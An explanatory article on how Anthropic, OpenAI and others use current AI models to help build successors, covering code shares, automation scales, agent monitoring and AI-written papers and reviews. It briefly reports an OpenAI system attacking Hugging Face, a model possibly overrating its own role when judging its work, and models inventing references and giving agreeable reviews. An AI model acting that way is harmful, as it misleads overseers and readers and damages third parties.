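# How AI research organisations use earlier AI systems to build later ones

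## What does it mean to build an AI system with the help of earlier ones?

AI research organisations use the models they already have to help build the next ones. Staff at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI ask language models to write code, run experiments, sort training data and draft documents, and part of that work goes into a newer, more capable model. This is a form of bootstrapping, in which people use their current tools to build better ones, which then help build the next. The help ranges from writing a few lines of code to the still hypothetical case of an AI system designing and training its successor with no people involved.

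Using an earlier AI system to build a new one can be fairly dull office work. A researcher might arrive to find that the script training her company's next model crashed overnight. She gives the script and the error log to the company's released model, which the new one will replace, and it finds the fault, corrects it and restarts the job. Around noon she asks it to summarise the forty small experiments that did finish, notices that one used the wrong data, and tells the model to leave that one out. Before going home she has it draft a message to the team that allocates computing time, and she softens the second paragraph.

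Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's account of how it uses its own Claude models, quotes an employee who remembers when colleagues asked one another, "Can you help me get this script running?" They now ask Claude, which is faster and doesn't need the favour returned, but the employee counts each such request as "a lost bid for human collaboration". In a larger case from the same account, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would normally expect two to three days. The comparison measures the speed of one task, not how much more the engineer produced that month or whether the next model arrived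 any sooner.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Developers start with pretraining. They run the network over vast amounts of text, have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjust the weights after each batch to make the right token slightly more probable. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, compares this to a big loop in a computer program that changes the weights slightly on each pass, and adds that collecting and cleaning the text is much harder than copying websites.

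A pretrained network is good at continuing text but bad at following requests, so developers train it further on examples of tasks with correct responses. The glossary of Harvard's Belfer Center calls this step instruction tuning. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The task, its grader and the simulated workplace around them together form an environment, and a developer needs a great many of them. Staff also evaluate the model during training and before release, testing what it can do and whether it behaves as they intend. Outsiders know the outline of this process better than the details. As the software company Arize observed, the big labs mostly stopped publishing their methods around the time of GPT-4, which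 made Microsoft's 109-page report on training its MAI-Thinking-1 model in 2026 a surprise.

Researchers run hundreds of small experiments before the long training run, so these stages give a poor idea of how they spend their time. Each experiment follows a loop. Somebody has an idea, perhaps that removing near-identical web pages from the data would help. Somebody writes the code, trains one small model with the duplicates and one without, and compares them. The team then decides whether to include the change in the next big run, test it at a larger scale or drop it, and the result usually suggests another idea.

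*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with AI companies, officials and academics. It draws on a small interview study that divides AI research into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Research scientists typically create hypotheses and design experiments, while running and analysing experiments falls more to research engineers, and everyone reads and writes messages. The paper notes that there is no widely accepted picture of the work yet, but this division helps explain where earlier models first became useful. According to *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study, software engineering makes up a large part of AI research, and language models learned to write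 software early. People have kept more of the work of choosing which experiments deserve computing time, because it depends on research taste, the skill of picking problems and knowing which results to trust.

### Compilers, Engelbart and Good

Programmers use the word "bootstrapping" for a way of building compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run. The word comes from the phrase "pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps", which in the nineteenth century was an example of something impossible. Designers of a new programming language often want to write its compiler in the language itself, but at first nothing exists that can translate such a compiler. So they write a small, crude compiler in another language and use it to translate a fuller one written in the new language. The fuller compiler can then translate its own source code and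 later versions of itself.

Programmers call a compiler self-hosting if it can compile its own source code. NELIAC was the first high-level language to have one, in 1958. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language LISP in LISP, and tested it inside an existing LISP interpreter, a program that executes code directly without translating it first. They improved the compiler until it could compile itself.

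Compiler builders can also check their work by building the full compiler twice, the second time with the result of the first, and comparing the two outputs. Any difference reveals a bug. No check this simple exists for an experiment plan that a language model wrote, so somebody has to read it or try it out. The analogy is also limited because a compiler contributes no ideas to its successor. People come up with every improvement, and the old compiler only translates what they wrote.

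Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, applied the same pattern to people and their tools. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a research programme for the US Air Force's office of scientific research. A published version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. The means included skills, language and working habits as well as tools, and Engelbart expected all of them to develop together. This work led to a strategy he named bootstrapping, which was to improve the means of improvement. A group that builds tools for intellectual work should use them in its own next round of building, so that progress in one round helps the next. The researcher with the crashed script fits this description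 closely, because her own capability grows and she decides how to use it.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, started from the machine instead. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted from the online library organism.earth). The first of the talks behind this argument took place in October 1962, the month of Engelbart's report, according to a note reproduced on the blog flyingpenguin.

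The step from the definition to designing better machines is hard to fault, because the definition already includes being better at design. The explosion also requires that each improved machine can find the next improvement without the search becoming too much harder, and that design sets the pace rather than the supply of chips or the time experiments take. Good's argument begins with a machine that is better than everyone at everything, so it gives little guidance about the machines AI companies now work with, which write code very well but choose research questions less well. Good did see similar unevenness in the computers of the time, and wrote in another passage on organism.earth that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

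Later writers called the idea recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news analysis from June 2026, traces it from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who developed it in the 2000s and 2010s.

Observers disagree about what the present practice most resembles. Toner and colleagues found that some see it as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as a mundane extension of ordinary software, comparable to using a modern programming language instead of machine code, or a spreadsheet instead of paper. The history of compilers supports the second view. Compilers made programmers far more productive and helped to build better compilers, yet in more than sixty years this has not led to an intelligence explosion. But a new compiler leaves programmers with much the same job of deciding what the program should do, whereas each new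 generation of AI models, according to Toner and colleagues, takes on tasks that previously needed a person.

### Two routes from an old model to a new one

An older model can shape a newer one by fixing scripts, analysing experiments and drafting messages for the staff who build it. Some of this work improves the software that runs a model more than the model itself. The newsletter Turing Post describes how OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics processors. Faster kernels make a model cheaper to run without changing its weights. The company can spend the savings on further experiments, but showing that those produce a more capable model requires separate evidence.

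The other way is through training itself, where the new model learns partly from the older model's outputs. Developers use models to filter training text, write synthetic data (training examples produced by a model instead of a person) and grade answers during reinforcement learning. Toner and colleagues report that labs now use language models as judges on a massive scale. One company employee at their workshop was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone.

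The environments show that a single piece of work can contribute to a new model by both routes. The employee asked for code, and that code then became a place where a future model would practise. The two routes still need different kinds of checking. A colleague can read a script or a table, and if she rejects the script, its influence mostly ends there. The effect of a million grades from a model acting as judge is spread across the new model's weights, billions of numbers that nobody can simply read through. An engineer may therefore be careful about every line of code she accepts and still know little about what the judge has been rewarding.

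### Assistance, delegation and recursive self-improvement

How much the AI system decides is separate from the route its work takes. In assistance, a person chooses each step and reviews each result, as when a researcher asks for a function and pastes it into her own program. In delegation, the person sets a goal and judges the result, and the system works out the steps in between. Delegation usually requires a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and continue over many steps towards a goal. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human involvement.

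AI R&D automation is the wider term. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models, and automating it means handing its tasks from people to AI systems, in part or in full. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses the term in nearly this sense, for the growing delegation of research work. Toner and colleagues define it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. Their definition would awkwardly exclude a tool that half the staff used every day if it saved no time. Defining automation as the handover of tasks leaves its effect on speed to be measured separately.

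Within one company, AI systems will work with different degrees of independence at once. Turing Post points out that a model may have wide freedom in how it writes a kernel but need detailed guidance on the research question. The degrees are also not sharply separated. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and that in an important sense it is already under way. Researchers in China have tried to define the degrees with a five-level scale, which Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes. People lead development at the lower levels, and AI systems direct more of it at the higher ones.

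Recursive self-improvement has a looser and a stricter meaning, and some public disagreements about it arise from that difference. Turing Post applies the term whenever an improvement increases a system's ability to produce further improvements, and treats doing so without human direction as a stronger claim. Even under the looser meaning, a training script written by a model qualifies only if it makes the next round of development more effective. The AI Security Institute reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention needed, and Anthropic likewise means a system that can develop its own successor autonomously. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The question is fair because the successor is usually a different network with different weights, and a whole enterprise of people, code, chips and models improves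 from one generation to the next.

Nobody has yet achieved recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable. On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, but this is delegation, because the intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published later that month, takes the prospect of an explosion very seriously but still treats full automation as something that some experts expect within a few years. At the end of November the AI Security Institute found that AI systems were proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

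### From copied snippets to agents

The move from assistance to delegation took about three years. Anthropic says that until 2023 its staff worked like those of any other technology company, typing code and documents on their laptops. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into a text editor and ran themselves. If the code failed, they copied the error message back into the chatbot.

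Coding agents made that step unnecessary. Anthropic released an early version of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Such agents could edit whole files, run the code, read any errors and try again. By 2026 they could also pass hours of work to other agents. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take twelve hours. These figures are for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Anthropic's timeline has one more entry, dated "20XX?", for AI systems that build and train models themselves.

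## How much of the coding and experimenting at AI labs do AI systems do?

Claude now writes most of the new code at Anthropic, and OpenAI's coding agents run for more total hours than the people directing them work. How much of the research AI systems do depends on which parts of a delegated task one counts.

### From request to merge

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model should see mathematical text throughout its training or mostly near the end. She asks a coding agent to train a small model each way and compare them on a set of maths problems. The agent finds and reads the program that feeds text to the model, then writes a short plan to add a setting that controls when each source of text appears, try it on a tiny run, and start the two real ones. It writes the code, but the tiny run fails. The agent reads the error, finds that it counted documents instead of tokens, and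 tries again. An hour later both models are training, and the agent checks on them every few minutes.

The model trained on maths late scores much higher. The researcher is suspicious, because the effects in similar experiments she has run were usually small. She looks more closely and sees that this model got twice as much maths in total. She tells the agent to rerun both with the same total amount of maths, and most of the difference disappears.

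The new setting is still useful, so the agent proposes merging it into the company's shared codebase. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. A colleague then reads the agent's change, asks for a clearer name for the setting, and approves it.

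The agent wrote nearly all of the merged code for this task, and four experiments were run, two of them worthless. Counting code or experiments would miss the researcher's one-sentence observation that so wide a gap was probably a mistake, which saved the result.

### More than 80% of the code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic calculates this share from the merged lines that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. If the researcher in the example had Claude write a script to plot her results and never merged it, the script would count only towards the leaders' estimates.

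The lower figure probably understates Claude's share of even the merged code. Anthropic's tracing has gaps, and other programs automatically generated some of the lines it can't trace to Claude, so people typed fewer than one line in five.

Claude's four-fifths share of the code doesn't measure its share of the engineering, partly because some of that code would not exist without it. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Such fixes raise Claude's share of the code and help to explain an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but they don't replace work a person was going to do. The share also leaves out how much a person contributed before Claude wrote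 the code. Code counts as Claude's whether an engineer described the function down to the last detail or only asked Claude to "make this faster".

To assess whether the code does its job, Anthropic looks at whole sessions with Claude Code, which it sorts into four levels of difficulty. The hardest are open-ended problems, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like. In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of these, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions and passed one only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

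The maths experiment would have failed by this standard because the researcher had to step in. If she had overlooked the mistake, it might well have passed. The record looks much the same whether a user accepts a wrong result or a right one, so any judge relying on it, human or AI, would have trouble telling the two apart. Anthropic also cautions that changes in workload can move the success rates in the short term. The rise is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but 76% is the share of sessions that went smoothly, and the share with correct results could be lower.

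Code also has to be readable enough for the next engineer to build on. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though some disagree.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex help to create itself?

Besides writing code, agents watch training runs, read logs and look after computing clusters, which is harder to count than lines of code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) called the new model the company's first "that was instrumental in creating itself", meaning that staff used early versions of the model to improve the training of later versions and to help deploy them.

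The research team had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, monitor and debug the training run. Codex also tracked patterns throughout training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes, and built applications that showed researchers how the model's behaviour differed from its predecessors'. Engineers used it on the harness, the software around a model that gives it files and tools and shows it the results. When some users ran into odd failures, the engineers used Codex to find bugs in how the harness presented information to the model. They also used it to find out why the system so rarely reused stored computation. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of graphics processors as traffic rose and fell.

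Only part of this work could have changed the model itself. Better traffic management improves the product but doesn't change the weights. A fault in the training run can spoil or delay the model, so the monitoring and debugging are the best support for the word "instrumental".

GPT-5.3-Codex also analysed its own performance. While a small group was testing it, a researcher wanted to know how much more work it got done per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users reacted and whether the task moved forward. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and wrote a report. According to the report, users were happier and the model was making more progress with fewer questions. A person can read the rules and try them on a few logs, which is easier than checking an unexplained verdict, though a product's report on its own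 success still calls for caution.

OpenAI's list does not include Codex choosing the network's design, setting the aims of its training or deciding that it was ready for release. OpenAI said the recent improvements came from research projects across the company that had taken months or years, and that Codex had sped them up. The news article *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* called headlines that Codex had "built itself" an overstatement, and pointed out that some other software firms already used such tools for deployment, debugging and test results.

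We can't tell from benchmark scores how much Codex contributed to GPT-5.3-Codex. The new model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, up from 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, the score rose from 56.4% to 56.8%. Both results reflect the combined work of Codex and OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI had no second team training the same model without Codex.

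### A list of everything AI researchers do

Examples like these don't show what fraction of the whole job they cover. Measuring that requires a list of the job's tasks. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, which describes about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks that belong to each. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", but the first task listed for that occupation is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers practically everything such a researcher does.

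Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a finer list. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and its list, which came out in June, has over sixty tasks in six categories:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and tests, and keep the hardware and the released models working.
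- Analyse experiments, models and other people's work.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Each category has smaller parts. One part of "Run", for instance, is watching training runs, catching problems as they appear and fixing them. Epoch's researchers split a task whenever they thought AI systems would take over its parts at very different times. They were especially careful with tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to try a training recipe at a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI systems will be able to do them. In the maths experiment, choosing the question belongs to "Decide", most of what the agent did belongs to "Build" and "Run", and the researcher's suspicion belongs to "Analyse".

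Epoch also rated how far current AI systems automate each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. For a training run that has started to go wrong, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | Name | Who finds and fixes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | The engineer, without any AI |
| 1 | Marginal | The engineer, who looks up an error message with a chatbot |
| 2 | Assists | The engineer leads and checks everything, and AI speeds up some parts |
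| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and the engineer makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the job from a general request, and the engineer supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI, from start to finish, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch built the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and describes its ratings as quite subjective. It also recognises that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. If they do, a list of what people do today would miss most of what matters. For example, agents that can pass information to one another directly may never need to write a memo.

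### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

Anthropic adopted Epoch's scale within three months. In September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed that AI developers measure three things: how much of AI R&D the AI systems perform, how well people oversee the agents, and how developers divide up their computing power. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) that, on the first measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, and that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly.

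"Leads" is level 4 in the table, so a person still supervises and approves this 26% of the work. The figure is for August, up from below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude was fully autonomous in none of it. Subtracting the 26% leaves over 60% of the work at exactly level 3, where Claude does large pieces and a person stays closely involved. Level 3 therefore describes an ordinary day at Anthropic in August better than either the 26% or the 80% of code.

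To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, including 378 at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement.

This covers far more of the job than a count of code, but it has weaknesses. Claude both investigated and judged its own role, so if it tends to overrate that role, the bias could enter at both steps. The sample also comes from written records, so it probably misses useful decisions that never reach Slack, such as a researcher dropping a bad idea. The rise from under 1% to 26% in half a year is also partly a product of the scale, because a task counts in full as soon as it passes from level 3 to level 4. If many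 tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have been enough to move them all over it.

At this scale, people can't read every step an agent takes. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, of which its monitoring software had blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system looks at finished work and picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These figures don't include checks that engineers may make on the tasks they gave to agents.

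### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, mostly measures how much the company's staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, and explains that the total includes agents running in parallel and subagents started by other agents. Four agents that run together for two hours therefore make one agent-workday, even if they all follow the same false lead. An agent can write in minutes what would take a person all afternoon, but it can also spend a night on a question that a colleague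 would have answered at once, so 3.1 agent-workdays can't be converted into an amount of human work.

Agent use varies widely among researchers. The median researcher by agent usage used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Given this roughly twelvefold gap, the heaviest users probably account for much of the agents' running time, and a typical researcher may have well under three agents' worth of help.

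The number of experiments per active experimenter, which is more directly relevant to research, rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest point since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex grew as the number rose, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal, and researchers with more processors would run more experiments even without Codex. OpenAI points this out, and the count alone cannot separate the two causes. A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge, as the two wasted runs in the maths example show.

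OpenAI also used Epoch's six categories to sort the tokens that its coding agents produced. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Staff were also asking one another for technical help less often. High-level planning, which falls under "Decide", remained a very small share of the tokens.

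This fits with OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but token counts are a bad measure of planning. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines. If agents made half the planning decisions at OpenAI, planning might still be a small part of their output. Better evidence that they don't comes from the company's own description of who decides and from how often people have to correct the agents on much smaller matters.

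### The research intern

OpenAI announced in the same publication that it had built a research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines the intern as a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days, with a person directing the work. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher.

Both conditions in the definition make it easier to meet. Somebody has to define the task well before the intern starts, which is often the hard part of research. Somebody also has to direct the work, and OpenAI has data on how much direction its agents need. It used an AI classifier to review tasks that researchers had given to agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and examined those whose outcomes it could verify. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, people had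 intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim. But most successes on tasks of half a day or more involved a person who noticed a problem or at least had something to add. OpenAI's definition mentions tasks of a few days, which are several times as long, and the company found that more complex tasks need more steering. However, the six months include older and weaker models, so the September agents may have needed less help than the average suggests.

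OpenAI's success rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 76%. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person stepped in, while Anthropic counts a session as successful only if nobody had to correct the agent. The corrected maths experiment would therefore count as a success at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removes much of the more exploratory research.

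### Who can use the best models

Researchers outside these companies can buy access to most of the same tools, but often later and in smaller amounts. In April 2026, R&D World reported that Anthropic's Mythos model led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks Anthropic had measured, and that the company didn't plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's staff were already using it, and the company's chart of success rates has separate entries for Mythos Preview during internal access and afterwards.

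Budgets also matter. A university group of ten people who each used AI as much as OpenAI's median researcher would pay about $6,000 a day at list prices, or $1.5 million over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but it gives up computing power it could have sold or used for training. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to models and large budgets for running them could reinforce each other, though cost limits this. A lab with the best agents may develop the next model sooner, and its staff will then have that model first too.

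A developer can also restrict what its customers do with a model. In June 2026 Anthropic limited outside use of Claude for developing frontier models, then withdrew the limits after protests. Such limits would keep rival developers from using Claude for work that Anthropic's own researchers use it for every day.

Even a lab's own researchers can't always use its strongest model freely. In August, a few weeks after an OpenAI system attacked the company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026), OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It moved work with Astra into more secure research environments. Within a week, the allocation of processors to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss, so the researchers mostly carried on with weaker models.

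### What the companies leave out

The detailed figures describe Anthropic and OpenAI and can't be used to estimate how much agents do at Google DeepMind, Meta or Chinese developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Even for Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish. Toner and colleagues described the evidence on AI R&D automation as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". The releases have since become more detailed. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and examined usage data from Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025), and a year later it was sorting thousands of tasks by level of automation. But each company still chooses its own measures, and neither has published the records others would need to repeat the count.

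METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a high level of access to Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since a precise account of which research tasks agents do well would help a competitor. However, the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement of how the evidence supports its conclusions, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

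Both companies have proposed ways to improve on this. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures such as the 26% figure. OpenAI wants a legal requirement for companies to publicly track how close they are to recursive self-improvement. A common requirement would also have to define success, or one company could still report as a success what another would report as a failure.

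## How are AI systems used for papers, reviews and correspondence?

AI researchers use language models to read, write and review papers, and they now ask a model many questions they would once have asked a colleague. Faster writing helps them build the next model if useful results reach the right people sooner, but it also produces more text that someone has to read and check.

### From literature search to rebuttal

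Suppose the researcher who tested when a model should see mathematical text wants to publish her result. She first asks a model whether anybody has already tried this. It searches the web and returns a dozen papers with a line about each, and she opens the four that sound closest. One is about computer code, not maths. If the model had worked from memory instead of searching, it might also have cited a nonexistent paper with a believable title and well-known authors.

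She then gives the model her notes and asks for an outline. The outline opens with the large but spurious gap from her first run, because she wrote more about it in her notes than about anything else. She moves it to an appendix. The model drafts the methods section well, since it can read the code that ran, but in the introduction it calls a difference of half a point "substantial", and she removes the word. The model also writes the script that draws the figures. While proofreading, it corrects her grammar and finds a number in the text that doesn't match the table.

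Some months later the reviewers ask her to repeat the experiment on a larger model. An agent runs it and drafts a reply, and she decides which criticisms to concede.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, lets authors use models to help draft papers. Under its 2026 policy, they must disclose this use and take responsibility for whatever the model produced. The help mostly saves authors typing time. They still have to open the references and compare the figures with the data, and a draft that already reads well makes it tempting to skip these checks.

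### How much of the text models write

It is hard to be sure that a model wrote a particular paragraph, but easier to estimate how much of a large collection of text was written by models. Liang and colleagues developed a method for making such estimates in 2024. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) summarises that method and later work.

The method relies on the words that models overuse. Researchers take text that people wrote before ChatGPT, have a model write comparable text, and count how often each word occurs in both. For computer science papers, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025), a model expanded short skeletons into full text. Suppose "pivotal" occurs in 1% of the sentences people wrote and in 9% of the model's. If it occurs in 3% of the sentences in this year's papers, and a share α of those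 sentences came from a model, then

3 = 1 × (1 − α) + 9 × α

and α is 0.25, or a quarter of the sentences. The real calculation looks for the share that best fits many words together.

Liang and colleagues used this method to estimate that language models had substantially modified 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. They then applied it to 950,000 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found a steady rise in language model use, with the largest growth in computer science. Kobak and colleagues studied 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that authors had used a model for at least 13.5% of those from 2024.

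Such estimates can be too low or too high. Some authors delete "delve" because they have heard it looks suspicious, which hides a model's work, while people who read model-written text all day may start to use words common in it themselves. Word counts also can't distinguish an author who wrote every sentence and had a model polish them from one who typed a short request and accepted the result.

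*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) used a list of 379 marker words and found that, by the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained more of them than one would expect from human authors. Comparing this with the earlier figure of 13.5% overstates the increase, because the earlier study used only abstracts, and whole papers contain far more text in which a model's typical words can appear. LLM use is probably almost as common in computer science. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found rapid adoption in computer science and engineering in 2023, a year before psychology changed significantly.

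Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on all of the roughly 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The detector classifies each paper segment by segment. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 61% of the papers were mostly human-written, while in 9% more than half the text came from a model. Several hundred seemed to be entirely AI-written.

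The 9% and 89% figures are compatible because a paper with one polished section can show traces of a model and still be mostly human-written. Pangram's detector had no false positives on ICLR and NeurIPS papers from before 2022, although some of those papers were in its training data. That test can't measure how much AI text the detector misses, so the true share could be higher.

### The reviews at ICLR

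Conferences ask volunteers, many of them authors themselves, to read and score submitted papers. Pangram found more AI text in these reviews than in the papers. It found that 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI and that more than half showed some AI involvement, including light editing. On reviews from 2022, the same software mistook about one human review in a thousand for a lightly AI-edited one and none for a fully AI-written one. Pangram again ran this test itself, but false positives at that rate couldn't account for the 21%.

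Each paper received about four reviews. If the fully AI-written reviews had been distributed at random, roughly three in five papers would have received at least one.

Emi also found that reviews containing more AI text were longer and gave higher scores. Emi argues that reviewers who used a model only to phrase their opinions would give the same scores as anyone else, so the higher scores suggest that reviewers relied on the model's judgement too. This is plausible, since models tend to give agreeable answers, but the comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that reviewers who use models heavily are more generous anyway, or less willing to spend time looking for flaws.

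ICLR lets reviewers use a model to correct spelling and grammar. Reviewers who have a model write the whole review may break the conference's code of ethics, because they present the model's opinion as their own and may breach the paper's confidentiality. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the penalties for false claims, invented references or other signs of careless use in a review can include rejecting the reviewer's own submissions without review.

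Emi cites the economist Alex Imas, who argues that whether a conference should forbid useful AI reviews depends on whether we want human judgement in peer review. If we don't, the conference could run the model itself. If we do, AI reviews are a problem because they take so little effort to produce that they will soon crowd out human ones, and checking whether an AI review is any good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. Many authors also have a model criticise their paper before they submit it, so an AI review repeats feedback they already have.

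### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to prove than AI-written sentences, because anyone can look for the cited paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented references from NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference. They appeared in at least 53 of the 5,290 accepted papers, about 1%, and had passed review by experts on the kind of AI systems that invent references.

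The number of papers citing works that don't exist rose quickly at conferences on language processing. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one such citation. Half of these papers were at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences.

Counts of invented references depend on careful checking by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started from 464 suspicious references in the computing education literature and could confirm only 30 as invented. In one, the title and venue were real but every listed author was wrong. The true numbers are probably higher, because a count limited to confirmed cases will miss some.

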